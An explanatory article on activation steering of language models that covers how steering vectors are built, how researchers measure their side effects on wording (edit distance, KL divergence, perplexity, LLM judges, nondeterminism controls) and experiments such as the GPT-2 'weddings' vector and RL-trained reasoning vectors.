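# How broadly activation steering changes the wording of language model outputs

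## What activation steering is and three ways its effect can be broad

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour while the model generates text. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. This can make the model agree with its user more often, for example, or refuse more requests. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. The behaviour the researcher wants to change is called the targeted behaviour, and any other change in the text is a side effect. Experiments have produced quite different results on how far side effects extend, partly because "far" can mean several things.

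### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next token is either drawn at random according to those probabilities or, in greedy decoding, is always the most probable one. It is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Changing one word early in a reply can therefore change the probabilities for all the words that follow.

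A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, then processes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token position separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Researchers call these internal numbers activations.

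After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the latest position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in one line:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final residual stream, LN normalises it, and W is the matrix that produces the logits. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one.

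Suppose the text so far is "The plan sounds" and only three tokens can come next: "good" with a logit of 2, "risky" with 1 and "odd" with 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If steering raises the logit of "risky" by 0.5, the probabilities become 57%, 35% and 8%. All three have changed, but greedy decoding still produces "good". If the logit of "risky" rises by 1.5 instead, the probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%, and greedy decoding produces "risky". Steering can therefore change the probabilities at every position of a reply and still leave most of its words the same.

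### The recipe for a steering vector

The usual recipe needs examples with the behaviour and examples without it. One runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The symbol h⁺ stands for the activations on examples that show the behaviour and h⁻ for those on examples that show its opposite. The result v, a difference of means, is the steering vector. During generation one adds it back at the same layer, for every token that the model generates:

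h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, and h′ is what the later layers receive in its place. The multiplier α sets the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and an α of zero leaves it unchanged.

An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference between the activations for just two prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs to average out noise, and this method, called CAA, is now a standard choice. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They differ only in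 the answer letter at the end, where the researchers record the activations, so the subtraction should cancel whatever has nothing to do with the behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) also randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, because otherwise the vector might capture little more than the difference between "A" and "B".

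Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect on held-out questions, which was layer 13 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 models. In one of their examples, the user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion. With a sycophancy vector at a strength of 2, the reply calls this a great idea and adds that it saves cooking and cleaning up. At a strength of −2, the reply declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

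Besides disagreeing, those two replies differ in tone, one breezy and the other measured, and only one contains nutritional information. Some of these differences follow from the change of opinion itself, since a reply that rejects a diet will normally give reasons. What counts as a side effect therefore depends partly on how the targeted behaviour is defined, and for some behaviours a vector with no side effects may be impossible.

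Experiments differ in where they add the vector and how they scale its strength, α, and both choices can affect how broad the effect is. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at all positions after the user's prompt. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it at the prompt's tokens as well, which also changes how the model processes the question. In CAA, a strength of 1 adds exactly the average difference between the two sets of examples. Ong and colleagues first rescale the vector to length one, then multiply it by a factor that evens out the size of the push across layers. A strength of 2 may therefore be a far larger or smaller push in one paper than in another.

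What the recipe has in common across these papers is that the addition is blind to context. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls it a learned bias, meaning a constant term. The same αv goes in whether the model is about to produce an opinion, a comma or the word "the". *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the method's main limitations, because the push takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. (Some later methods vary the push from token to token.)

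The effect on the logits is not constant, however. For small pushes, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate it as

change in logits ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activations at the steered layer. J depends on the text so far. One and the same vector can therefore raise the logit of "wonderful" at one position and do almost nothing at the next. Attention adds a further route, because the layers above the steered one draw on the altered residual streams of earlier tokens. And once a single word has changed, the model is continuing a different text. So although the intervention is uniform, nothing in the formula settles whether its effect on the writing is wide or narrow. That has to come from experiments.

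### Three meanings of "broad"

An effect can be broad because it changes the text at many positions. For example, a hotel's chatbot might answer a question about breakfast in 120 words while steered by a vector that targets enthusiasm. The vector might change "good" to "wonderful" and "nice" to "superb" and leave the other 118 words unchanged, or it might change almost every sentence. Both replies might get the same score for enthusiasm. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) add a random vector at each generation step, then train a classifier to identify, token by token, which vector was in use when the model produced the text.

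An effect can also be broad because it changes several properties of the text. Suppose a vector targets brevity, and someone asks how to descale a kettle. The unsteered answer has six friendly sentences and admits some doubt about the right amount of vinegar. The steered answer has two sentences, as intended, but it is also stiffly formal and expresses no doubt, so formality and stance have changed as well as length. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which steering changed the model's behaviour as intended, but the reply also lost depth of reasoning.

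The number of token positions that change does not measure how much a reply's properties change. A reply that opens with "Dear Sir" instead of "Hi" differs by only two or three tokens but is noticeably more formal. A reply could also swap dozens of words for close synonyms and score the same on every property measured. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports examples between these extremes, in which steering alters wording, tone, formatting and organisation, but the replies mostly keep to the broad aim of the instruction.

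The third way an effect can be broad is by changing the replies to many kinds of prompt. Suppose a vector that targets flattery was made from questions about politics, and a programmer asks the steered model to fix a bug. The effect is confined to prompts where opinions are at stake if the reply is word for word what it would have been without steering, but it is broader if the reply now calls the programmer's code elegant. The choice of test prompts matters a good deal because a side effect can only show up on prompts that allow for it. A test made up entirely of coding questions, for example, will reveal little about emotional tone. For this reason, Ong and colleagues use six sets of prompts, which include ambiguous requests, coding problems, angry messages, creative writing and questions on the edge of what a model should refuse.

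Averages over prompts can also mislead. An average effect close to zero could mean that a vector does nothing on any prompt, or that it has large effects on every prompt that cancel out. Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect on its targeted behaviour varied widely between inputs, and that for several behaviours almost half the inputs moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result from steering a small Gemma model on two multiple-choice benchmarks. A fixed vector constructed to favour correct answers favoured incorrect ones on questions where the model had given the incorrect answer more probability before steering.

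### Why breadth matters

Researchers often use steering as evidence about what a model represents internally. If adding v makes the text more formal, for example, v may be the model's representation of formality. This interpretation is weaker if v also makes the text longer, more hedged and less friendly, because v could then just as well represent something like "business letter", of which formality is one part. The more properties change together, the more interpretations fit the result, and the less the experiment supports any one of them.

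*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with refusal. An experiment that induces refusal by changing activations supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the researcher has found the mechanism behind refusal.

Venkatesh and Kurapath go further and argue that behaviour alone can never single out one vector. If a direction u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0, then v and v + u produce the same output to a first approximation, and there are infinitely many such directions. To test this, they added random directions at right angles to v for five traits in two models and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores differed on average by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered negligible.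 Two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions also got similar scores.

The mathematical argument is sound within its approximation, but the experiments are less decisive. Two opposed vectors would also get similar scores if neither changed sentiment much. More importantly, the classifiers in these tests scored only the targeted trait. Two vectors can make a text equally formal but differ in their other effects, so measuring side effects is one way to distinguish vectors that score the same on the targeted trait.

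Broad effects also matter in practice, because a company that installs a vector to make its assistant more concise may change more than the length of its answers. Ong and colleagues cite earlier findings that steering for concision can make a model seem less expert, and that steering towards harmless-looking output styles can weaken its refusals. The company would see shorter answers at once, but weaker refusals are easier to miss because they appear only when somebody sends a request the model should refuse.

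The experiments below differ in which of the three questions they answer. Adarsh and colleagues ask mainly about properties and score fifteen of them on answers to binary-choice questions. Ong and colleagues score 67 behaviours and pool the results over their six sets of prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) has eleven measures of side effects and a separate measure of whether steering carries over to other languages. Other experiments count changed words but don't score style. The same vector could change only a few words and still shift most measured properties, so a finding of one doesn't necessarily contradict a finding of the other.

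## How a change in wording is measured

Every measure of breadth uses the model's unsteered reply as a baseline. Some measures compare the words of the steered and unsteered replies, others score each reply separately, and KL divergence compares the probabilities used to choose the words. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of replies.

### Comparing the words

The strictest test is exact match, the share of prompts on which the two replies are identical token for token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare unsteered runs of the same model in two number formats. Exact match takes little compute and requires no judgment, but a reply with one changed comma counts as a mismatch, just like a reply on another subject.

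The position of the first differing token adds a little information. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) defines it as

d = min{t : y′ₜ ≠ yₜ}

where yₜ and y′ₜ are the tokens at position t in the two replies, and d is infinite if the replies are identical. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a comparison of programs for running language models, treats a late first mismatch as a sign of high similarity. That is reasonable as a rough guide, but d carries no information about anything after the mismatch. A steered reply that opens with "Great question!" and then repeats the unsteered reply word for word has a d of 1.

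Edit distance handles this case better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so the two added words would count as two edits. Word overlap ignores order and gives the share of words the texts have in common.

Neither edit distance nor word overlap measures change in meaning. Suppose the unsteered reply is "The plan sounds good, but it will cost more than you expect." If the steered reply is "The plan sounds good, and it will cost less than you expect," the edit distance is only two and ten of the twelve words are shared, but the claim about cost is reversed. If the steered reply is instead "It will cost more than you expect, but the plan sounds good," the meaning hardly changes and all twelve words are shared, but the edit distance is ten.

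Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The reordered reply should score close to 1, which is correct. But the reply with the opposite claim about cost may also score high, because it has the same topic and almost the same words. The score can also miss changes of tone, so a high similarity is better evidence that the reply stayed on topic than that its claims and tone stayed the same.

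In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) describe each text by several attributes, such as reading difficulty, instead of using a single similarity figure. They then check whether attributes changed that the user did not ask to change. They found such side effects when language models rewrote texts on request, without activation steering. The method can only find changes in the attributes that researchers choose to measure.

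### Scoring each reply on its own

Perplexity needs no list of attributes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the unsteered model reads the steered reply, and the researchers compute

H = −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the unsteered model gives to each token. Perplexity is e to the power H. A high value means that the unsteered model would have been unlikely to write this text. Because H is an average per token, it is no guide to whether the reply has become longer, and the researchers track the token count separately.

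Perplexity can also be calculated with the steered model as the scorer instead of the writer. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends measuring how steering changes a model's perplexity on existing high-quality text. This shows whether steering makes the model worse at predicting good prose, but not what the steered model writes.

A low perplexity can also hide a change in wording. Suppose the unsteered model gives "good" a probability of 0.52 and "risky" 0.48 at some position. Its perplexity on its own samples there is about 2.00. If steering makes the model write "good" every time, the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text falls to 1.92, because "good" was the more likely word, even though the steered model never writes "risky" there.

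LLM judges can score qualities that no formula covers, such as warmth or hedging, but the rating scale limits which differences they can record. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses GPT-4o-mini to rate fluency as 0, 1 or 2. This scale is enough to catch broken sentences, but a shift from plain English to sales language could leave every reply at 2.

Judges agree less on finer categories. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had six language models label replies to prompts that told a model to keep its values out of its reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the judges was 0.90 on whether a reply resisted the instruction or complied, but only 0.41 on which of three kinds of compliance it showed. Many side effects of steering require distinctions closer to the second kind.

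*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the differences a language model judge reports, since its judgments are noisy. One language model reads pairs of replies from the original and altered models and proposes a difference. Another then scores new replies from 0 to 100 on how well each fits that description, without knowing which model wrote them. If the scores don't separate the two sources, the proposed difference fails the test. The researchers applied the method to retrained and edited models, but it isn't specific to them.

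They also correct for the number of differences tested, which matters whenever a study scores many behaviours. At the usual 5% threshold, a study of 67 behaviours that steering did not affect would still report about three effects by chance. Their other warning is about tests that record only a "yes" or "no", because two models can give the same first token and then differ in how they explain, hedge or justify it.

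### KL divergence, token by token

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* asks evaluators to take the model's probabilities into account as well as its text. KL divergence does this directly. At one position, let p be the unsteered probabilities and q the steered ones. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) ln(q(w)/p(w))

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The result is zero if steering changes no probability at all, and otherwise positive.

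For a whole response the divergences add up. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, who use KL divergence to restrain a steering method, give the rule:

KL(response) = Σₜ E[KL(qₜ‖pₜ)]

Here qₜ and pₜ are the steered and unsteered probabilities for token t, given the same prompt and earlier tokens (the prefix). The expectation E is an average over prefixes generated by the steered model. The rule holds because the logarithm turns the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum, with one term per token.

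To estimate the total, one samples replies from the steered model and runs both models on each reply from the start, computing the divergence at every position. The values are added up along each reply and then averaged over the replies. Using replies from the unsteered model would give a different quantity. Bounds derived by Entesari and colleagues imply that the choice matters little for very small pushes, but a strong vector leads to prefixes that the unsteered model would hardly ever produce.

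Because both models read the same prefix, the rule separates the direct effect of steering from the later changes that follow from it. Suppose a vector acts only on the first token and turns "Yes" into "No". The rest of the reply may then be completely different, but both models assign the same probabilities to what follows "No", so every later term is zero. KL divergence therefore counts only the change at the first token, while edit distance would count the whole rewritten reply.

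Under greedy decoding, the same change to a token's logit can change the chosen token in one context but not in another. Suppose only two tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, and steering adds 0.4 to the logit of the second. The probabilities become about 0.42 and 0.58, so greedy decoding now picks the second token, and the KL divergence is about 0.020. If the probabilities start at 0.98 and 0.02, the same addition changes them to about 0.97 and 0.03. Greedy decoding still picks the first token, and the KL divergence is about 0.002.

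Du and colleagues state that a switch requires the push in favour of a rival token to exceed the gap between the two logits. In the example, a push of 0.4 easily exceeds the gap of 0.08 in the first case but falls far short of the gap of 3.9 in the second.

The divergences can also be checked by hand. For small pushes, Entesari and colleagues show, KL divergence is about half the variance of the change in logits, weighted by the unsteered probabilities. The change here is 0.4 for one token and 0 for the other, so with p as the probability of the second token the formula is

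KL ≈ ½ × 0.4² × p(1 − p)

This gives 0.0200 and 0.0016, against exact values of 0.0198 and 0.0020.

Positions where no word changes can still contribute a good deal to the total divergence. In a 200-token reply with 20 positions like the near-tie and 180 like the confident case, the near-ties together contribute about 0.40 and the confident positions about 0.37. Under greedy decoding, the words at the confident positions would all stay the same, so comparing the texts would miss almost half of the divergence.

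A small divergence per token does not guarantee similar text, though. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) set their steering strength by a formula meant to keep the divergence at or below 0.001. (They measure it in the other direction, from unsteered to steered, which makes little difference for small pushes.) At the 0.52/0.48 position, a push of 0.089 would stay within that limit and still switch the token. Their vector was meant to shorten reasoning, and it cut the length by 67% on one set of maths problems. They estimated the limit from 50 calibration states, so individual tokens may have exceeded it, but the result shows how much a small push repeated at every token can change the output.

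KL divergence does not measure changes in meaning. Replacing "good" with "fine" can increase it as much as replacing "safe" with "unsafe", and the total doesn't show whether the reply became ruder, longer or less confident. Calculating it also requires the probabilities from both the steered and unsteered models.

### Why the share of changed responses is a poor measure

With greedy decoding, the share of responses that differ from their unsteered versions can be high even when steering changes few tokens. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of switching. The chance that a 200-token response has no switch is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 0.13, so about 87% of responses differ somewhere, even though the average response has only two switched tokens.

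The share of responses that differ also depends heavily on length. With the same 1% chance per token, about 39% of 50-token responses would differ, and practically all 1,000-token responses would. A researcher could make a vector look broader just by letting the model write longer responses.

Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, observed this growth with length in a small Qwen model without any steering. They compared ordinary greedy decoding with a faster procedure that checks several guessed tokens at once. The two should give identical text, but they round numbers differently. The texts had diverged on 32% of 150 prompts by token 64, and on 60% by token 128. Those shares correspond to a chance of roughly 0.6% to 0.7% at each token that the texts first diverge there, not far from the 1% in the example.

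In practice, however, whether a token switches depends on the text. In three comparisons of this kind, Khan and R found that all 296 first differences occurred where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart. About 11% of positions were that close. A steering vector that always raised the second-ranked token's logit by 0.4 would therefore switch at least one token in nine along the same text, while one that raised the top-ranked token's logit would switch none.

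When one token switches, the rest of the reply changes too, because every later token has a different context. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in two 16-bit number formats on 100 maths problems. The replies diverged on 59 problems, and on 24 of those they also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

How much such a cascade matters depends on the task. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote identical text in both formats 26% of the time, but its programs had the same test outcome, pass or fail, on about 98% of the problems. On grade-school maths, the same model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 19% of prompts. Counting the responses that differ would not distinguish a harmless rewording from a changed answer.

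### The controls that a claim needs

A count of changed responses has to be compared with how often responses change without steering, which is often above zero. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, described a test of a large Qwen model at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding. The laboratory ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts.

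All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The replies diverged further after that, and the most common complete text appeared 78 times. Two unsteered runs picked at random would therefore have differed more than 92% of the time.

The cause was the batch size, meaning the number of requests the server processed together. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each addition involves rounding, so a different order gives slightly different logits, and this can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines used software that keeps the order fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

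The first control in a steering experiment is a repeated run at zero strength, with the steering code switched on but adding nothing. The machine, number format and batch size are the same as in the steered run. Any difference from an ordinary unsteered run then comes from the set-up, not the vector. When Khan and R repeated their ordinary decoding run unchanged, none of 60 replies differed. When they processed prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time, 69% of 150 replies differed. A study that ran steered prompts singly and unsteered prompts in batches could therefore find that most replies changed even without a vector.

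More precise arithmetic reduces the noise but may not remove it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy replies to maths problems across different computing set-ups. More than 90% of the replies diverged in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

If the model samples its words at random, two unsteered replies to the same prompt will usually differ, so the experiment needs a second zero-strength run to measure that difference. Suppose two unsteered replies share 55% of their words on average, and a steered and an unsteered reply share 52%. Steering can then account for only three of the 48 percentage points of difference. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* samples every response at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It compares average scores over many prompts, which evens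 out much of the sampling noise, but that noise remains in a comparison of individual pairs of texts.

To test whether the effect depends on the vector's direction or only on its size, researchers add a control vector of equal size, either random or built for something unrelated. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares its steering vector with a random one at right angles to it, using the same 100 random seeds for both so that chance in the sampling affects the two conditions alike. In Jalal-Kamali's test on a Llama model, the intended direction raised the rate of a behaviour from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of equal size changed nothing.

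Giving a random control vector the same length as the steering vector may not make the comparison fair. Entesari and colleagues point out that two directions of the same length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts. A random vector might leave the text unchanged simply because it barely changes the logits, which wouldn't show that the steering vector carries a special meaning. A fairer test would try several random directions, report the KL divergence each produces, and include a control strong enough to move the probabilities as far as the steering vector does.

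### How one score can hide a side effect

Even when good controls establish that steering changed something, a combined score may not show what changed. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes efficacy (whether steering alters the targeted property) from specificity (whether it alters only that property). It notes that researchers have studied efficacy far more than specificity.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models away from social stereotypes. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended. In the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and aggregate metrics hid this difference.

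Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with a sensible alternative and 20 with something irrelevant, and the score is the share of sensible alternatives. One steering vector turns 15 of the stereotypes into sensible alternatives. Another turns 15 of the irrelevant completions into sensible alternatives and leaves all 50 stereotypes unchanged. Both raise the score from 30% to 45%, but only the first reduces stereotyping. Reporting the three categories separately would show this difference.

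To explain their result, Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning may make a model's activations bunch together along fewer directions, so that a vector aimed at one behaviour also affects others. If they are right, measurements on a pretrained model could be a poor guide to the side effects in the fine-tuned version that people use.

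## Two experiments that found narrow effects on words

Two experiments give some of the clearest evidence that steering can have narrow effects. In one, a vector computed from the word "weddings" mainly raised the probability of words about weddings. In the other, a vector trained to improve a model's mathematics had its largest effect on the first word of the reply. Both experiments measured probabilities token by token and did not score the style of whole replies.

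### The wedding vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL in *Activation Addition* (2023), which they later revised as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and is a base model, meaning it was pretrained but not fine-tuned.

The researchers' method, activation addition, needs only two short prompts. They ran the model on the word "weddings" and recorded the residual stream as it entered layer 16 of 48. They did the same for a blank space and subtracted the second set of numbers from the first.

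They then added the result, at a strength of 1, only near the start of each test text, and did not score the predictions at the altered positions. Any effect on the remaining words must therefore have passed through attention.

Their first test measured how well the steered model predicted text on different topics. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "wedding", "bride" and "married". They ran the steered and unsteered models on every sentence and compared the perplexities:

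perplexity ratio = exp(−mean change in ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token in the document. A ratio below 1 means that steering made the text more predictable. The ratio fell as the share of wedding words in a document rose. In a follow-up comparison, it was 0.875 on wedding-related sentences, where the typical token became about 14% more probable, and 0.994 on unrelated sentences, where the typical token became less than 1% more probable.

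The follow-up also tested putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead of steering. On wedding-related sentences this worked almost as well as steering, with a ratio of 0.890. On unrelated sentences the ratio was 1.132, so the extra word made them harder to predict. The researchers took this as evidence that the vector does more than insert a hidden word.

For the second test they took 500 of the documents, about 500,000 tokens in all, and calculated the average change for each token that appeared more than 20 times. These are some of the largest rises and falls:

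| Token | Mean change in ln p | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.62 | 5.1 |
| br | +1.14 | 3.1 |
| wedding | +1.03 | 2.8 |
| OG | +0.87 | 2.4 |
| married | +0.86 | 2.4 |
| dress | +0.60 | 1.8 |
| Russian | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| Apple | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Image | −0.37 | 0.69 |

Most of the tokens that rose the most are obviously connected with weddings ("br" can begin "bridal"). "OG" is an exception, and the researchers conjecture that the model's representation of it overlaps with that of wedding words. The tokens that fell have no common theme, and they changed less. For most of the vocabulary, the changes followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

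Steering can multiply a word's probability several times and still leave the word unlikely. Where the next word in a document was "bride", the unsteered model typically gave it a probability of about 0.13%, and steering raised this to about 0.65%. At that typical probability, greedy decoding would still choose a different word.

The third test checked factual knowledge unrelated to weddings. The researchers used almost 30,000 short prompts from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, in which the model has to supply a missing word. For example, the expected answer to "A salad spinner is used to remove" is "water". They counted how often the right word was among the model's K most probable next tokens. Steering made a negligible difference at every value of K they tested.

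### What the wedding tests could not show

In all three tests, the model predicted each word from the document's original text, even where steering would have made it write a different word earlier. A changed word therefore could not affect the words after it, whereas it can when the model writes freely.

Perplexity also depends only on the probability of the word that the document contains. In the earlier example, "The plan sounds" could continue with "good" at 67%, "risky" at 24% or "odd" at 9%. If the document contains "good" and steering swaps the probabilities of the other two words, perplexity stays the same, although the model would now write "odd" more than twice as often. A ratio of 0.994 on unrelated text could also result from many small rises and falls that cancel out, and the bell-shaped distribution suggests that there were some of both.

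Turner and colleagues noticed that steering made the model worse at predicting runs of null characters, which are invisible filler codes in some web documents. They could not explain this side effect, and they removed such runs before measuring perplexity. The effect hardly matters for prose, but it shows that a test on existing text can detect side effects only on the kinds of text it includes.

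The researchers also tested text that the model wrote itself. In the main test, the prompt was "I went up to my friend and said", and the steered model wrote 200 continuations of 40 tokens for each of the 48 layers. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. In both this test and a further one with six prompts, the researchers counted only the nine wedding words, so a continuation that mentioned a bride once and was otherwise unchanged would have scored the same as one with a new plot and tone.

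One of their illustrations does show a wider change. From the same prompt, the unsteered model wrote a short dialogue between two people, one of whom says he can't help the other, while the steered model wrote a speech about an episode of something called "Wedding Season". They used a different vector here, made from two sentences about discussing weddings, and they picked their illustrations from small batches of attempts, so the example doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Still, a vector that changes the subject of a story will almost certainly change the rest of the story too.

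A control with a random vector raises a similar difficulty. The researchers gave the random vector the same size as one that targets anger, and it changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. Yet they saw little difference in the kind of text it produced. In the pair of continuations they print, both texts begin "right. I'm just not sure how to". The unsteered text then discusses teaching beginners to program, while the steered one recommends a page on GitHub. The two texts fail an exact-match test, but neither is angrier, ruder or less coherent than the other.

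The wedding tests also used a lower strength than most of the paper's demonstrations. Turner and colleagues describe strengths between 3 and 15 as typical, and they acknowledge that they don't understand when a large strength damages the model. (The right strength varies between vectors, so 1 may still have been a substantial push for this one.)

The choice of model also limits what these experiments show. The researchers note that GPT-2-XL was too weak for any test of reasoning. It also has no consistent assistant style, such as frequent hedging, a polite tone or refusals of certain requests, for steering to disrupt. The researchers repeated the wedding experiments on GPT-J, which is four times the size, and again found that the effect was concentrated on wedding-related tokens, but GPT-J is a base model too. The experiments are good evidence that a mild topic vector can leave most predictions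 on unrelated text nearly unchanged, but weak evidence about how steering affects the style of a modern chatbot's replies.

### A vector trained to improve reasoning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and found a different kind of narrowness. They trained their vectors with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, rather than computing them from examples of a behaviour.

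The researchers began with a vector of zeros at a single layer and kept all the model's weights fixed. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, and training adjusted the vector to make solutions with a correct final answer more likely. They did this separately for each layer of two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32. They targeted correct answers and did not specify any wording.

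They then tested the vectors on six sets of maths problems, with the models sampling their words at temperature 1. The average accuracies, in per cent, include a comparison with ordinary training of all the model's weights:

| Condition | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
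| Training all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, a vector at the last layer achieved about half the improvement of full training. In Llama it achieved about a fifth.

### Why a last-layer vector is a fixed bonus

After the last layer, only one step remains before the probabilities, the multiplication by the matrix W that produces the logits. If one leaves out the normalisation before that step, adding a vector v gives

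logits = W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

The first term contains the ordinary logits. The second contains one number for each token in the vocabulary and does not depend on h, so the vector adds the same bonus to "To", and the same penalty to some other token, at every position in every reply. In practice, the normalisation scales all the bonuses up or down together somewhat from one position to the next, but it doesn't change which tokens they favour.

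A vector added at an earlier layer has no such fixed effect, because later layers process the altered activations together with the context, and attention carries their effects to later positions. The last layer's output doesn't feed into any attention block, so a vector added there can influence the rest of a reply only by changing which tokens the model generates.

A fixed bonus still doesn't produce a fixed change in probability, because of the softmax. If a single token with probability p receives a bonus of b, its new probability is

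p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

Suppose b is 2. A token with a probability of 27% rises to 73%. One at 98% gains less than two percentage points, and one at 0.01% reaches only about 0.07%. The bonus has a large effect only when the favoured token already has a substantial probability but is not nearly certain.

The first word of a solution is often such a place, because a reply could reasonably begin with "To find the area", "The area is", "We need" or "Let". Halfway through an equation, "To" is almost never a plausible next token, so the same bonus has no noticeable effect.

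### "To" and "Step"

Sinii and colleagues first compared the last-layer vector with each token's row of W. In Qwen the closest match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. In Llama the vector was not closely aligned with any one token. The highest similarities were 0.12 for "final" and 0.11 for "Step".

They then measured how the vectors changed each token's probability at each position of the reply, using 1,000 maths prompts. In Qwen, the largest increase was for "To", and it was concentrated at the first generated token. In Llama, the increases were also concentrated at the first token, and the largest was for "Step". The same two words had the largest increases when the researchers trained new vectors on a second set of maths problems.

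To check whether the first word caused the improvement, they removed the vector, added "To" to the end of each prompt and let the original Qwen model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points with both greedy decoding and sampling, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This may be because "To" tends to introduce a sentence such as "To solve this, we first need", which leads the model to work through the problem before answering.

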